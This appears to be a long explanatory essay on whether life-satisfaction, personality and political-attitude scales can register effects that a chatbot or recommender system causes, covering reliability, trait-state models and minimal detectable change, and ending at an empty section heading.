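# Whether social-science scales respond to changes an AI system can cause

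## What it means for a scale to respond to an AI system

A social-science scale is a fixed set of survey questions whose answers researchers combine into one score. The score represents a construct, which is something researchers want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as loneliness, life satisfaction or dislike of the other political party. Psychologists and political scientists built many of these scales to compare people with one another. Designers of chatbots and recommender systems (the software that picks the posts and videos in a feed) now also use them as anchors, which define what a system's objective should improve. An anchor can guide a system only if its scores change when the system changes something in people's lives.

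Suppose a team runs a chatbot that people consult about relationships, work and hard decisions, and wants to stop training it only on which replies users like. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that providers should offer an opt-in mode optimised for long-term well-being, and they name the Satisfaction With Life Scale as one instrument for evaluating such a mode in studies. Suppose the team goes further and makes the scale its target, so that a chatbot counts as better if it raises users' scores.

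The psychologist Ed Diener and three colleagues published the scale in 1985. The University of Illinois' *Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS)* page describes it as a measure of "global cognitive judgments of satisfaction with one's life" that takes about a minute. People rate their agreement with five statements from 1 to 7, so totals range from 5 to 35. The first statement is "In most ways my life is close to my ideal." The next three cover the conditions of the person's life, their satisfaction with it, and whether they have got the important things so far. The last is "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing."

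### Reliability, validity and the size of an effect

Life satisfaction is the construct here, and the five statements are the scale. A user's score may stay the same when their life gets better, or rise when it hasn't.

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from health research, where trials have long relied on questionnaires. COSMIN, an initiative on the selection of health measures, put its definitions to a panel of 43 experts in psychology, epidemiology, statistics and clinical medicine over four written rounds in 2006 and 2007. Mokkink, Terwee and colleagues (2012), in *COSMIN checklist manual*, give the results. Reliability, in the panel's narrower sense, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences between people:

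reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of error)

If users' true scores have a variance of 20 and error adds another 5, reliability is 20/25, or 0.80. A common way to check reliability is to question the same people twice, before their lives are likely to have changed much. Hinz, Mehnert-Theuerkauf and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population*, list earlier studies of the Satisfaction With Life Scale in which scores correlated at 0.82 over two weeks and 0.81 over four. Error also determines the minimal detectable change, which is the smallest change in one person's score that exceeds measurement error.

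Validity is the degree to which a scale measures the construct it claims to measure. A loneliness scale that asked only how many friends someone has would be reliable, since people give much the same number each time, but it would measure the size of their social circle, and a person with twenty friends can be lonely. Researchers can't check a life satisfaction score against a person's true life satisfaction, so they test validity through predictions. For example, satisfied people should be less anxious and feel better supported. In Hinz and colleagues' survey of 4,999 adults in Leipzig, life satisfaction correlated at −0.41 with anxiety and 0.41 with social support.

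In the same survey, the average score was 27.0 and the standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of scores between people, was 5.2. Researchers state effects as fractions of the SD so that they can compare effects across scales with different ranges. A rise of 2.6 points on this scale is 0.5 SD. An effect of 0.05 SD is about a quarter of a point, which the chatbot team would see if one user in four raised a single answer by one step and everyone else answered as before.

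### Telling people apart and tracking change

COSMIN defines responsiveness as the ability of an instrument "to detect change over time in the construct to be measured". A score that changes because of something other than the construct, such as users' gratitude to a friendly chatbot, does not show responsiveness.

A scale can be reliable and valid and still not respond to change, because researchers often build scales for another purpose. Kirshner and Guyatt (1985), in *A methodological framework for assessing health indices*, separated three uses of a measure: discriminating between people, predicting an outcome, and evaluating change over time. They argued that the requirements of these uses compete at many stages of building a scale. Guyatt, Feeny and Patrick (1993), in *Measuring Health-related Quality of Life*, give the example of thyroid disease. A questionnaire meant to separate thyroid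 patients from other people would leave out fatigue, because so many people without the disease are tired. A questionnaire meant to measure whether treatment helps would make fatigue a key question, because it matters so much in patients' daily lives.

The example involves two different ratios of signal to noise. When a scale is used to tell people apart, the signal is the spread of scores between people, and the noise is the random variation in each person's own answers. When it is used to track change, the signal is the shift in score among people who really got better or worse, and the noise is how much scores shift among people who stayed the same. A tape measure separates adults by height almost without error but would not show the benefits of a new diet. Conversely, if nearly every user answers a question with a 3 before a new feature and a 4 after it, the question registers the change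 in nearly everyone, even though its reliability is close to zero because users' answers barely differ on either day.

The Satisfaction With Life Scale came out of the first tradition. *Validation of Subjective Well-Being Measures Using Item Response Theory* (Al Nima, Cloninger and colleagues, 2020) describes how Diener's group wrote 48 candidate statements and ran a factor analysis, a method that finds questions which people tend to answer alike. They kept the ten statements most closely tied to a common factor, then removed near-duplicates until five remained. They never selected statements for how much the answers change when someone's life improves, so a statement that responds poorly to change could stay in. The fifth statement asks people to judge their whole life so far, and a chatbot that helps someone this month cannot alter how their twenties went. When Hinz and colleagues questioned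 their participants again after six years, they correlated the change in each answer with the change in the rest of the scale. The correlation was 0.39 for the fifth statement and between 0.56 and 0.62 for the other four. Most of the scale therefore does move together when people change, and Hinz and colleagues judged it appropriate for assessing change. But six years of ordinary life bring bereavements, marriages and new jobs, which affect people much more than most software can.

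Questions that group together at one time may also change at different rates. Lumen Learning's *Change-Sensitive Tests*, a textbook chapter, describes a study by Kopta and colleagues that used a 90-item symptom checklist with psychotherapy outpatients. A factor analysis at a single time point had put the items in one category, but during treatment they separated into three. Acute symptoms such as anxiety and depression improved quickly, chronic distress more slowly, and character problems slowest. A total score over all the items would obscure these differences. The chapter also gives three criteria, from the psychologist Warren Tryon, for choosing items to test an intervention. Answers should change in people who receive the intervention, stay the same in people who do not, and not change because of measurement error, in which Tryon included practice with the questions, the wish to look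 good and the expectation of improvement.

The chatbot team can do a first check without collecting data. *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies* (Mokkink, Terwee and colleagues, 2010) suggests a "thought test" of whether every answer on a scale would change if the construct changed. Roughly all of them would on a scale of general life satisfaction, but not on a checklist of stressful events, such as a job loss, a divorce or a death in the family, because each event adds to stress separately. An assistant that helped a user keep a job would change only one answer on that checklist, so the total would understate the value of the help.

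### How to show that a scale is responsive

Researchers disagree about what counts as proof that a scale is responsive. COSMIN treats responsiveness as part of validity. It says the only difference is that validity concerns a single score and responsiveness concerns a change in score, so both should be tested the same way. Before collecting data, researchers write down the direction and size of the relation they expect between changes on the scale and changes in other things, then check whether the data match.

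In an early example, Guyatt and colleagues describe a trial run of a questionnaire for inflammatory bowel disease, which 42 patients filled in twice, a month apart. The investigators had made ten predictions. They expected changes in the emotional questions to correlate above 0.5 with changes on an established emotional scale, and found 0.76. They expected changes in general symptoms to correlate above 0.3 with changes in an index of disease activity, and found 0.04. Three of the ten predictions held, five missed narrowly and two missed badly, which Guyatt and colleagues read as moderate support. The chatbot team could make and test similar predictions, using the Leipzig data as a guide. In that data, people whose anxiety fell tended to gain in life satisfaction (the changes correlated at −0.30), and so did people whose social support grew (0.21).

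Many researchers had used a quicker method, giving a scale before and after a treatment and dividing the average change by the standard deviation of the starting scores. They judged the scale responsive if this effect size was above 0.8. The COSMIN panel considered this method inappropriate, reasoning that an effect size describes the treatment rather than the questionnaire.

Angst (2011), in *The new COSMIN guidelines confront traditional concepts of responsiveness*, replied that this discards good evidence. When researchers give two scales to the same patients at the same times, the treatment is the same for both, so any difference between the effect sizes must come from the scales. He compared this to pointing two cameras at one scene to learn which takes the sharper picture. He also objected that, under the alternative, researchers can write as many hypotheses as they like, and the usual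 cut-offs for how many must succeed are arbitrary. A prediction that one correlation will exceed another by at least 0.1 counts as met whether the two turn out to be 0.60 and 0.71 or 0.01 and 0.99.

An effect size alone does not show whether a scale responds to change, according to the COSMIN reply printed with Angst's article. If the effect size is zero, either the treatment did nothing or the scale missed its effect. A large effect size can also mislead. Suppose three scales of the same construct give effects of 0.80, 0.40 and 0.15 for a treatment that researchers had good reason to expect to work moderately well. The middle scale is then the best of the three, and the first may be registering change in people who have not changed. The reply does accept effect sizes as evidence when researchers have stated beforehand how large the effect should be.

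Angst is right that a side-by-side comparison removes the treatment's effect from the calculation, and that COSMIN's hypotheses depend a good deal on judgment. But the comparison shows only how much two scales differ. If one gives 0.8 and the other 0.4, the gap doesn't show which is closer to the true change. His argument also assumes that both scales measure the same construct. Suppose the chatbot team runs a trial with the Satisfaction With Life Scale and the WHO-5, the World Health Organization's five-question scale of recent mood and energy, and only the WHO-5 score changes. The Satisfaction With Life Scale may be too insensitive to detect a change, but it could just as well be correct, if the chatbot lifted people's mood and left their lives as they were.

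COSMIN's argument is stronger on null results, which a team with a broad well-being target should expect often. To interpret a null result, the team needs a separate reason to believe that some users' lives changed. The COSMIN manual warns against inferring this change from the treatment's known effectiveness when the evidence for that effectiveness comes from the same study that is testing the scale.

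### Four jobs for a measure

How responsive a scale has to be depends on how the team will use it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of 18 people, with seven large content-ranking platforms represented. It distinguishes four senses in which a platform can be said to maximise something. The table lists these senses and what each would require of a scale. The last column is an inference from the role and is not part of the paper's scheme.

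| Role | What the measure helps decide | Time available | What a scale would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term in the ranking function | Which item a user sees next | None: the value must exist before the item appears | Take different, predictable values for different items |
| Launch test | Whether to release a feature | 1–2 weeks | Shift on average within days |
| Holdout comparison | Whether a team's features did good over a longer run | 6–12 months | Show a small, lasting gap between groups |
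| Company-wide goal | Whether the team or company is succeeding | No fixed period | Follow the company's work more than outside events |

The ranking function is the formula that scores every candidate post for each user. The Satisfaction With Life Scale cannot be used in it unmodified, because nobody has a life-satisfaction score for a single post. Platforms instead use item-level surveys, which ask about one piece of content ("is this item worth your time?"). They survey a small sample of users and train a model to predict everyone else's answers. One platform at the workshop said the correlation between predicted and actual answers is typically about 0.2. A designer can also have a model score content against the wording of scale items, but that score describes the content, not the user.

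For a chatbot, the nearest counterpart is the reward used in training. Raters compare two replies, and training makes replies like the preferred one more likely. Anderson and colleagues explain why long-term outcomes are hard to use in this process. They arrive late, are hard to observe across many users, and give little indication of which of many replies caused them. Training therefore comes to rely on signals that are plentiful and quick to arrive.

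A launch test is less demanding, since only group averages have to differ. This makes it possible to use surveys about a person's overall experience or attitudes (user-level surveys), such as the Satisfaction With Life Scale. Still, a week or two is very little time for people's judgments of their whole lives to change. A holdout, a randomly chosen group that stays on the old version of the system, gives slow effects months to build up, though they may also fade in that time. A company-wide goal has no such comparison group, so a scale that responds well to real changes in people's lives can still work poorly as a goal, because a recession or an election moves it more than the product does.

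### From a system's action to a changed answer

Between anything a system does and a number on a questionnaire lies a chain of causes:

action → exposure → experience → state → lasting attitude → report

An AI system changes a scale score through a series of steps, any of which can fail. The system acts, for instance by ranking hostile posts lower, so users see fewer of them. This improves some users' state, meaning how they feel on that occasion. If this happens often enough, they may come to see their lives or their opponents differently and choose a higher answer on the scale.

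Some users never encounter the change, which shrinks its average effect. If one user in ten switches on an opt-in coaching mode, and the mode raises those users' life satisfaction by 0.3 SD, the average over all users rises by 0.03 SD. Users can also experience the same thing differently. A message may hurt one reader and amuse another, depending on who sent it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which Instagram found that recent product changes had reduced the reported severity of bullying but not how common it was. A survey that asked only whether bullying had happened would have missed the drop in severity.

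A better experience online is then only one influence on mood, alongside sleep, work and family. A change in mood, in turn, may not change lasting attitudes. Anderson and colleagues point to research showing that people habituate, so short-term gains in well-being may not last. Mood and lasting attitudes can even move in opposite directions. Hard exercise hurts at the time and brings pride later, and a chatbot that challenges its users might lower their mood this week and improve their lives by next year. At the last link, the wording and the answer options can hide a real change. Workshop participants said that users asked to rate something from 1 to 5 seldom choose anything below 4, and that "worth your time" is too low a bar to separate the fairly good from the very good. Answers can also change without a real change, when people expect to feel better and answer accordingly.

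An effect shrinks as it passes along the chain, even when every link works. Suppose a ranking change shifts exposure by 0.8 SD, and each later link passes on half of what reaches it. Experience then moves by 0.4 SD, state by 0.2, lasting attitude by 0.1 and the reported score by 0.05, which is the quarter of a point on the Satisfaction With Life Scale calculated earlier. Platforms have seen a similar pattern. Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes often alter what users report seeing and experiencing, seldom alter satisfaction with the platform enough for an experiment to detect, and typically move well-being or polarization by less than 0.05 SD. One platform's summary was that "a narrow scope works," meaning that it is possible to reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers but quite difficult to raise their general well-being.

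A team that measures only the last outcome in a chain of effects and finds no change cannot tell where the effect stopped. If it also asks the same users what they saw, how they experienced it and how they have felt this week, it can at least identify the last step that changed.

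## Separating stable differences from passing states

If life satisfaction scores don't change after a launch, the chatbot team may suspect that the scale measures something fixed in people, such as temperament. Psychologists investigate this by surveying the same people repeatedly and dividing the differences between their scores into a stable part and a temporary part. A large stable part is the usual argument against using life satisfaction or political ideology as an anchor.

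### Splitting a score into trait, state and error

The latent state-trait model, which the psychologist Rolf Steyer and his colleagues developed, treats a person's score on one occasion as a sum:

Yᵢₜ = μₜ + Tᵢ + Oᵢₜ + Eᵢₜ

Y is the score of person i on occasion t, and μ is everyone's average on that occasion. T is the trait, meaning how far the person usually stands above or below the average. O is the state, meaning how far this occasion has moved them from their usual level, and E is random error. The model assumes that T, O and E are unrelated to one another, so their variances add up:

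Var(Y) = Var(T) + Var(O) + Var(E)

To estimate the three variances, researchers need at least two measures of the construct on each of at least two occasions. Suppose they split a scale into two equivalent halves and give both to the same users today and again in a month. Each half has a variance of 25. One half correlates with the other at 0.80 on the same day and at 0.60 a month apart.

Answers given a month apart share only the trait, so multiplying their correlation of 0.60 by the total variance of 25 gives a trait variance of 15. Answers given on the same day also share the occasion, which raises the correlation by 0.20 and gives a state variance of 0.20 × 25 = 5. The remaining 5 is error. If the team asked only one question per occasion, it would see the correlation of 0.60 but couldn't tell whether the other 40% of the variance came from changing moods or careless answers.

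In this example, the trait makes up 15/25 (60%) of the total variance but 15/20 (75%) of the reliable variance, which excludes error. Published estimates use both bases, which are easy to confuse.

### Adding a part that drifts

Some changes fit neither "trait" nor "state". A long illness may lower someone's satisfaction for three years and then stop mattering. The psychologists David Kenny and Alex Zautra therefore added a slowly drifting part, A:

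Yᵢₜ = μₜ + Tᵢ + Aᵢₜ + Sᵢₜ, where Aᵢₜ = b × Aᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + Uᵢₜ

From one survey to the next, a person keeps a fraction b of their drifting part, and new events add U. S is the part that does not last until the next survey. Kenny (2013) calls this the STARTS model, for stable trait, autoregressive trait and state, in *Longitudinal Models*. He notes that when each survey has only one measure of the construct, S also contains the measurement error.

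If the surveys are a year apart, the correlation between two answers k years apart is:

correlation = trait share + drifting share × bᵏ

Suppose 36% of the variance comes from the trait, 32% from the drifting part and 32% from the rest, and b is 0.85. The shares are close to published estimates for life satisfaction, but b is only illustrative.

| Time between surveys | From the trait | From the drifting part | Correlation |
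|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 1 year | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 5 years | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 20 years | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

A researcher with only the monthly surveys would conclude that 68% of the variance was fixed, but after twenty years the figure for the same people and scale would be 37%. Any statement that a scale is "mostly trait" therefore needs a time span.

The drifting part makes the model hard to estimate. The model needs at least four waves of data, and Kenny recommends about ten, with many participants. *Empirical and Conceptual Problems With Longitudinal Trait-State Models* (Cole, Martin and Steiger, 2005) used simulations to show that an earlier version of the model tends to produce improper solutions when there are too few people or waves. Kenny's own example uses depression scores from 433 adolescent girls, surveyed four times at six-month intervals.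 The estimated stable trait was zero. About 69% of the variance in depression belonged to the drifting part, of which 87% carried over from one survey to the next. But a year and a half is a short time to distinguish a fixed trait from something that drifts so slowly, so the zero doesn't prove that depression has no stable part.

### Estimates for life satisfaction and daily mood

The most quoted estimate for life satisfaction comes from a 2004 study by Michael Eid and Ed Diener, who surveyed people a few weeks apart. *Life Satisfaction Set Point* (Fujita and Diener, 2005) summarises the result as 74% of the reliable variance due to stable differences, 16% to the occasion and the rest to random error. Reliable variance contains no random error, so that description can't be quite right, but the figures make sense as shares of the total variance, with 10% left for error. Stable differences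 then account for 74/90, or 82%, of the reliable variance.

Over longer periods the stable share is much smaller. *Stability and Change of Well Being* (Schimmack, Krause and colleagues, 2010) used the German Socio-Economic Panel, which asks the same people every year to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. The study combined 15 years of answers with a second interview that some participants gave after six weeks. Answers correlated at 0.72 over six weeks and 0.57 over a year. Purely random error would lower both correlations equally, so the gap reflects real changes in satisfaction during the year. Over the whole period, trait and state each accounted for about half of the reliable variance. The reliability of the single question was 60–70%, so the trait accounted for only about 30–35% of the total variance.

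Richard Lucas and Brent Donnellan found a similar result when they applied the STARTS model to two national panels in *How stable is happiness?* (2007). Between 34% and 38% of the variance in scores was fixed, and another 29–34% drifted. The studies also used different questions. Eid and Diener used the five-statement Satisfaction With Life Scale, while the panels used a single question. Still, the table above would lead us to expect a drop like this when the period grows from weeks to years.

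Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from nearly the same correlation. Schimmack and colleagues recount that Paul Costa and his co-authors found a correlation of 0.48 over nine years and concluded that the environment has little effect on well-being. Ruut Veenhoven estimated about 0.40 over ten years and concluded that the environment has a strong effect. Costa's team treats most of the instability as measurement error, while Veenhoven treats it as real change. Checking either assumption requires a separate estimate of the error, such as the one from the six-week interviews.

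Fujita and Diener studied the 3,608 people in the same German panel who had answered every year from 1984 to 2000. They compared each person's average satisfaction over the first five years with their average over the last five, and the two averages correlated at 0.51. The difference was statistically significant for 24% of people (18% fell and 6% rose), where chance alone would produce 5%. Almost 9% of the sample moved by three points or more. So most people have a recognisable usual level of satisfaction, but that level can change.

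A team that measures daily mood instead of life satisfaction will still pick up stable differences between people. Nathan Hudson, Lucas and Donnellan followed people's day-to-day affect, meaning their pleasant and unpleasant feelings, over two years and found that a third to a half of the variance was stable. Switching to mood therefore changes the mix of trait and state less than one might expect, although half or more of the variance is still left for things that change.

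### Party, ideology and single issues

Political scientists have debated the same problem with political attitudes since the 1960s. Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people have no settled opinion on policy questions and make up an answer during the interview. In a 2002 book, Donald Green, Bradley Palmquist and Eric Schickler treated party identification as a lasting social identity that people adjust their other political views to fit.

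Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared two accounts of how people answer the same question year after year. Under "settled dispositions", people have a baseline, stray from it for passing reasons and return. Under "active updating", a change becomes the new baseline. Kiley and Vaisey tested these on 183 measures from the General Social Survey, a large American survey that questioned the same adults three times over four years. They predicted each person's third answer from the first two:

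expected third answer = α + φβ × second answer + (1 − φ)β × first answer

The parameter β, called consistency, measures how well the first two answers predict the third, and φ measures how much more the second answer matters than the first. If people return to a baseline, φ is 0.5 because both answers are equally informative. It approaches 1 if changes last, because the second answer then makes the first redundant.

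One survey question was whether abortion should be legal after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it all three times, 257 changed their answer between the first survey and the second. If all those changes were temporary, about half of the 257, or 129, would still give the new answer the third time, but 147 did. The extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, are the only evidence of lasting change. Yet φ for this question was 0.62, higher than for three quarters of the measures. About 40% of the measures showed no evidence of updating.

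The political questions differed a good deal:

| Question | Consistency of answers | Do changes last? |
|---|---|---|
| Party identification | Highest of the political questions | More often than for other political questions |
| Left-right identity | Higher than for spending priorities | Weak evidence, and none after age 30 |
| Public spending priorities | Low | Some evidence |
| Legalising marijuana | High | Weak evidence |
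| Gay marriage | High | Yes, at a time when party leaders were changing position |

Party identification held steady, as Green, Palmquist and Schickler would expect. But when people did switch party, the change tended to last, while changes in left-right identity tended to reverse. Kiley and Vaisey read this as evidence that people change party to match their ideology. Converse's account fits the spending questions well, but it fits the abortion and marijuana questions poorly because people answered these two quite consistently.

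The practical difference for a designer is that some survey answers rarely change, while others change and then revert. Suppose a news recommender shifts opinions on public spending during a two-week launch test. Answers about spending vary a lot between surveys anyway, and the shift may be gone by the next one. A shift in party identification would be much harder to produce but more likely to last.

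Kiley and Vaisey's model can overstate stability, because measurement error looks the same as a change that reverses. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley 2021) used a different statistical method to analyse the same measures separately in each of three panels, which gave 536 cases. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of cases and active updating in 16%. Vaisey and Kiley stress that "settled" describes the four years studied, and that such attitudes can still change permanently if circumstances change.

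According to *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), studies using short panels tend to conclude that attitudes rarely change permanently in adulthood, while a growing number using long panels find changes after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes part of the disagreement to model comparisons, which can establish whether people change but not how much. The 71% figure has this limitation because it counts the cases in which one model is favored, whereas a designer cares more about the size of a change.

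### Why a stable score can still move

None of these estimates shows that a scale would fail to respond to a new system. A test-retest correlation measures how consistently people keep their positions relative to one another. Suppose four users have life satisfaction scores of 15, 20, 25 and 30 before a new feature and 17, 22, 27 and 32 after it. The correlation is exactly 1, even though everyone has gained two points, or 0.38 of the standard deviation in the Leipzig survey. In the equations above, the gain appears in μₜ, the average on each occasion, which doesn't contribute to the trait or state share.

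Kenny's data on adolescent girls contain a real shift of this sort. Their average depression score fell from 6.03 to 4.79 over the four surveys, about 0.25 SD. His trait-state analysis used only the variances and covariances of the scores, so the fall could not affect its results. Kiley and Vaisey point out a similar limitation in their own model, where the constant α absorbs any shift that moves everyone in the same direction.

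People's ranking can stay stable even if everyone moves together, but on most General Social Survey questions the average hardly moved over four years either. Vaisey and Kiley found that a model with fixed dispositions and an unchanging average fitted 83% of their cases acceptably.

Scores may also be stable because people's circumstances are. Fujita and Diener found that household income was about as stable as life satisfaction. Incomes persist largely because people keep the same jobs and skills, but a pay rise would still show up at once. Life satisfaction could persist for similar reasons if someone's marriage, health and home stay the same, and researchers running a panel study would count all of that stability as trait.

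Part of the stability probably comes from temperament, since twin studies find a strong genetic component in well-being. Schimmack and colleagues find that the stable part of life satisfaction correlates at 0.97 with the stable part of people's average satisfaction with their income, health, housing and leisure. They take this as a sign that the same dispositions influence both. The correlation could also arise because people's incomes, health and homes stay much the same and determine how satisfied they are with life as a whole.

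Blood pressure shows even more clearly that a stable measure can still respond to treatment. In the data Fujita and Diener used, it was more stable than life satisfaction, with systolic readings two years apart correlating at 0.84 early in the study. Yet drugs lower blood pressure, and the correlation dropped to 0.54 as the participants aged, which Fujita and Diener attributed to some of them taking medication. Nobody could have predicted how well the drugs work from a correlation measured before they were common.

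Stability estimates describe how stable people's scores were through ordinary life during the survey years, but they are still some guide to what a modest product can do. If years of ordinary events leave most people near their usual level, a slightly better feed is unlikely to move them far from it. An experiment can still look for small effects, and a stable scale helps because each user's earlier score predicts much of their later one, so adjusting for it removes noise from the comparison.

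### Losing a job

Evidence from unemployment counts against the idea that life satisfaction always returns to a fixed level. In a 2004 study, Lucas, Andrew Clark, Yannis Georgellis and Diener followed more than 24,000 Germans over 15 years. Satisfaction dropped sharply when people lost their jobs, and on average it recovered only partly, even after they found new work.

A scale can respond to unemployment and still look stable because few people lose their jobs in a given year, so even a large effect on them hardly changes the correlation between one year's answers and the next. Suppose 5% of a panel become unemployed between two annual surveys, regardless of how satisfied they were before, and each loses one point on the 0–10 satisfaction question. The standard deviation between people in the German panel was 1.78 points, so each of them falls by 0.56 SD, while the panel's average falls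 by only 0.05 points, or 0.03 SD. The job losses lower the correlation between the two surveys from 0.570 to 0.566.

The effect of losing a job doesn't show in the correlation and is very easy to miss in the overall average. It becomes obvious when researchers compare the scores of people who lost their jobs with their own earlier scores and with the scores of people who kept theirs. The same holds for an assistant that helps a few users a great deal. Researchers should first judge a job-search tool by its effect on people who were looking for a job, provided the team identified them before the tool could affect who was looking.

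*The Measurement of Variability and Change in Life Satisfaction* reports on 4,034 people in a Dutch panel who answered three single questions and a longer scale in four annual surveys. The single questions contained more variance specific to the occasion than the longer scale, but they were less sensitive to the loss of paid work. A high share of such variance is therefore not a good substitute for evidence that a measure responds to change.

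The case of job loss shows that life satisfaction can change. But few apps affect anyone that much, so the case provides little evidence about whether a chatbot can change life satisfaction.

### Three months with a coaching app

Personality traits should be even harder to shift than life satisfaction. *Personality and Life Satisfaction in the SOEP* (2019) uses the German panel to estimate how stable each is from one year to the next, after removing measurement error. The estimate is 0.95 for life satisfaction, 0.98 for four of the "Big Five" personality traits, and 0.94 for the fifth, conscientiousness.

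Mirjam Stieger and her colleagues tried to change these traits with a smartphone app called PEACH. *PEACH, a smartphone- and conversational agent-based coaching intervention for intentional personality change* (Stieger, Nißen and colleagues, 2018) set out the design in advance. It was a randomised trial in which a control group waited before getting the coaching. The 1,523 adult participants each chose a trait to increase or decrease. According to a later paper on the intervention, *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention promote personality change?*, participants talked to a chatbot twice a day for three months. The chatbot gave them information, feedback, encouragement and small tasks to carry out in daily life. The most popular goals were to reduce negative emotions (27%), become more conscientious (26%) and become more extraverted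 (25%).

In results published in 2021, people who received the coaching reported greater change in their chosen trait than the control group did. Their self-ratings rose by 0.52 SD if they wanted more of the trait and fell by 0.58 SD if they wanted less. Ratings by friends, relatives and partners rose by 0.35 SD for people who wanted an increase but did not change significantly for people who wanted a decrease. The changes were still there three months after the coaching ended. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, a follow-up analysis, calls the trial the strongest evidence so far that an intervention can change broad traits in people who are not patients.

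There are good reasons to discount some of this. Participants picked the trait themselves, spent three months working on it and then rated themselves on it, so they had reason to notice progress or to imagine it. The outside ratings support the increases much better than the decreases, although friends may have known about the coaching. The control group waited only one month, so there was no untreated comparison for the remaining two months or the follow-up. The participants had also volunteered to change, unlike most people who open an app.

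It is also uncertain what changed. The follow-up analysis raises the possibility that narrower parts of a trait, or even single questions, change differently from the trait as a whole. A person who practises planning each evening might give higher answers about being organised, and so raise their conscientiousness total, without becoming more dependable or hard-working. Nor is it clear that anyone's stable trait, as the STARTS model defines it, changed. A gain that lasts three months and fades over the next two years would belong to the drifting part, and only a longer follow-up could distinguish it from a change in the stable trait.

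Despite these doubts, the trial is evidence against treating stability as a limit on what an intervention can do. Most of these traits are more stable than life satisfaction, yet both self-reports and outside ratings showed increases within months. The increases took daily effort towards a goal that each person had chosen. If the quarter of users who wanted to be more extraverted each gained 0.52 SD and the rest did not change, a team that used extraversion as an anchor for everybody would see an average rise of only 0.13 SD.

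## Calculating the smallest change that can be detected

An average rise of 0.13 SD would be impossible to recognise in one person's answers, but an experiment with about a thousand people in each group would usually detect it, because the errors in individual scores largely cancel when researchers average them. The chatbot team therefore needs to calculate both the minimal detectable change for a single user and the minimum detectable effect for a comparison between groups.

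### One user's score

Suppose a user scores 22 on the Satisfaction With Life Scale and 28 two weeks later. To judge whether this rise is real, the team has to know how much scores move when nothing has changed. If the scale's reliability is r, the error variance is SD² × (1 − r). Its square root is the standard error of measurement (SEM), the typical size of the error in one score:

SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

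If the test-retest correlation is 0.80, close to published figures, and the SD among users is 6.5 points, the SEM is 6.5 × √0.20 = 2.9 points. The assumed SD is higher than the 5.2 found in the Leipzig survey because a chatbot's users may well vary more among themselves than the mostly middle-aged and older residents of one city.

A change involves two scores, each with its own error. The variances of independent errors add up, so among people who have not changed, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2 × SEM, or 4.1 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 95% of these people will shift by less than 1.96 times that amount. This gives the formula for the minimal detectable change (MDC) in *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires* (de Vet, Terwee and colleagues, 2006):

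MDC = 1.96 × √2 × SEM = 8.1 points

The user's six-point rise could easily be error. Scores are whole numbers, so the user would have to gain at least nine points for the change to be detectable, for example by moving up two steps on four of the statements and one step on the fifth. Someone who starts at 27, the Leipzig average, could not improve detectably, because the scale ends at 35.

Psychotherapy researchers use the same reasoning in the reliable change index, which Jacobson and Truax (1991) explain in *Clinical Significance*:

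index = (second score − first score) ÷ (√2 × SEM)

In the worked example, a client's score on an imaginary measure rises from 32.5 to 47.5. With an SD of 7.5 and a reliability of 0.80, the index is 15/4.74 = 3.16. A value above 1.96 would be unlikely without real change, so the index and the minimal detectable change always lead to the same conclusion. The chatbot user's six-point change gives an index of 1.46, which is below that threshold.

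Jacobson and Truax also considered where the client ended up. Clients in the example average 40 before treatment and well-functioning people average 60, so at 47.5 the client is still below the midpoint of 50 and has improved but not recovered. *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, a later review, notes that researchers now estimate reliable change in several ways, partly to allow for practice effects, and should report which one they used.

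The 5% error rate produces many false positives when a product has many users. Among a million people whose satisfaction has not changed, about 50,000 will cross the threshold, about 25,000 of them upwards. A team looking for success stories could mistake those 25,000 for people the product had helped.

The same noise makes the scale a poor reward for one user's conversations. If the chatbot raises someone's satisfaction by 0.05 SD, or a third of a point, the noise in the change score is about 13 times as large as the effect. Ignoring ties, that person's second score will be higher than the first about 53% of the time, barely more often than by chance. Training can still use a noisy reward by averaging it over many users, but the team then needs enough users to tell one version of the chatbot from another, so the group calculation applies.

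### How long to wait between the two surveys

The team estimates r by surveying the same users twice while their chatbot stays the same, with enough time between surveys for people to forget their first answers. According to Mokkink and colleagues, researchers often consider about two weeks appropriate. The team can also ask people at the second survey whether anything has changed and leave out those who say yes.

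Hinz and colleagues list retest results for the Satisfaction With Life Scale over various intervals, along with their own six-year result. The last column shows the smallest detectable change each result implies if the SD is 6.5.

| Time between surveys | Test-retest coefficient | Implied detectable change |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 0.74 | 9.2 points |
| 4 weeks | 0.81 | 7.9 points |
| 10 weeks | 0.70 | 9.9 points |
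| 1 year | 0.73 | 9.4 points |
| 6 years | 0.66 | 10.5 points |

The figures come from different groups of people, which probably explains why they don't fall steadily with time. They also show how rough the figure of 8.1 points is. The six-year value is too high to use as a measure of error because many participants' lives changed in that time, and the formula treats all of that change as noise.

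Some researchers skip the second survey and use Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from how closely the answers to different questions agree on one day. Alpha was 0.88 in the first Leipzig survey, and using it would lower the detectable change to 6.2 points. Mokkink and colleagues reject this shortcut because it leaves out variation between occasions.

The choice between alpha and a two-week retest depends on whether a bad week should count as error. Alpha counts it as part of the person's true score, while the retest counts it as error. For a scale of lasting life satisfaction, the retest is the better choice. A mood scale should detect a bad week, so a two-week retest would exaggerate its error and the team would need a much shorter interval.

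### The difference between two groups

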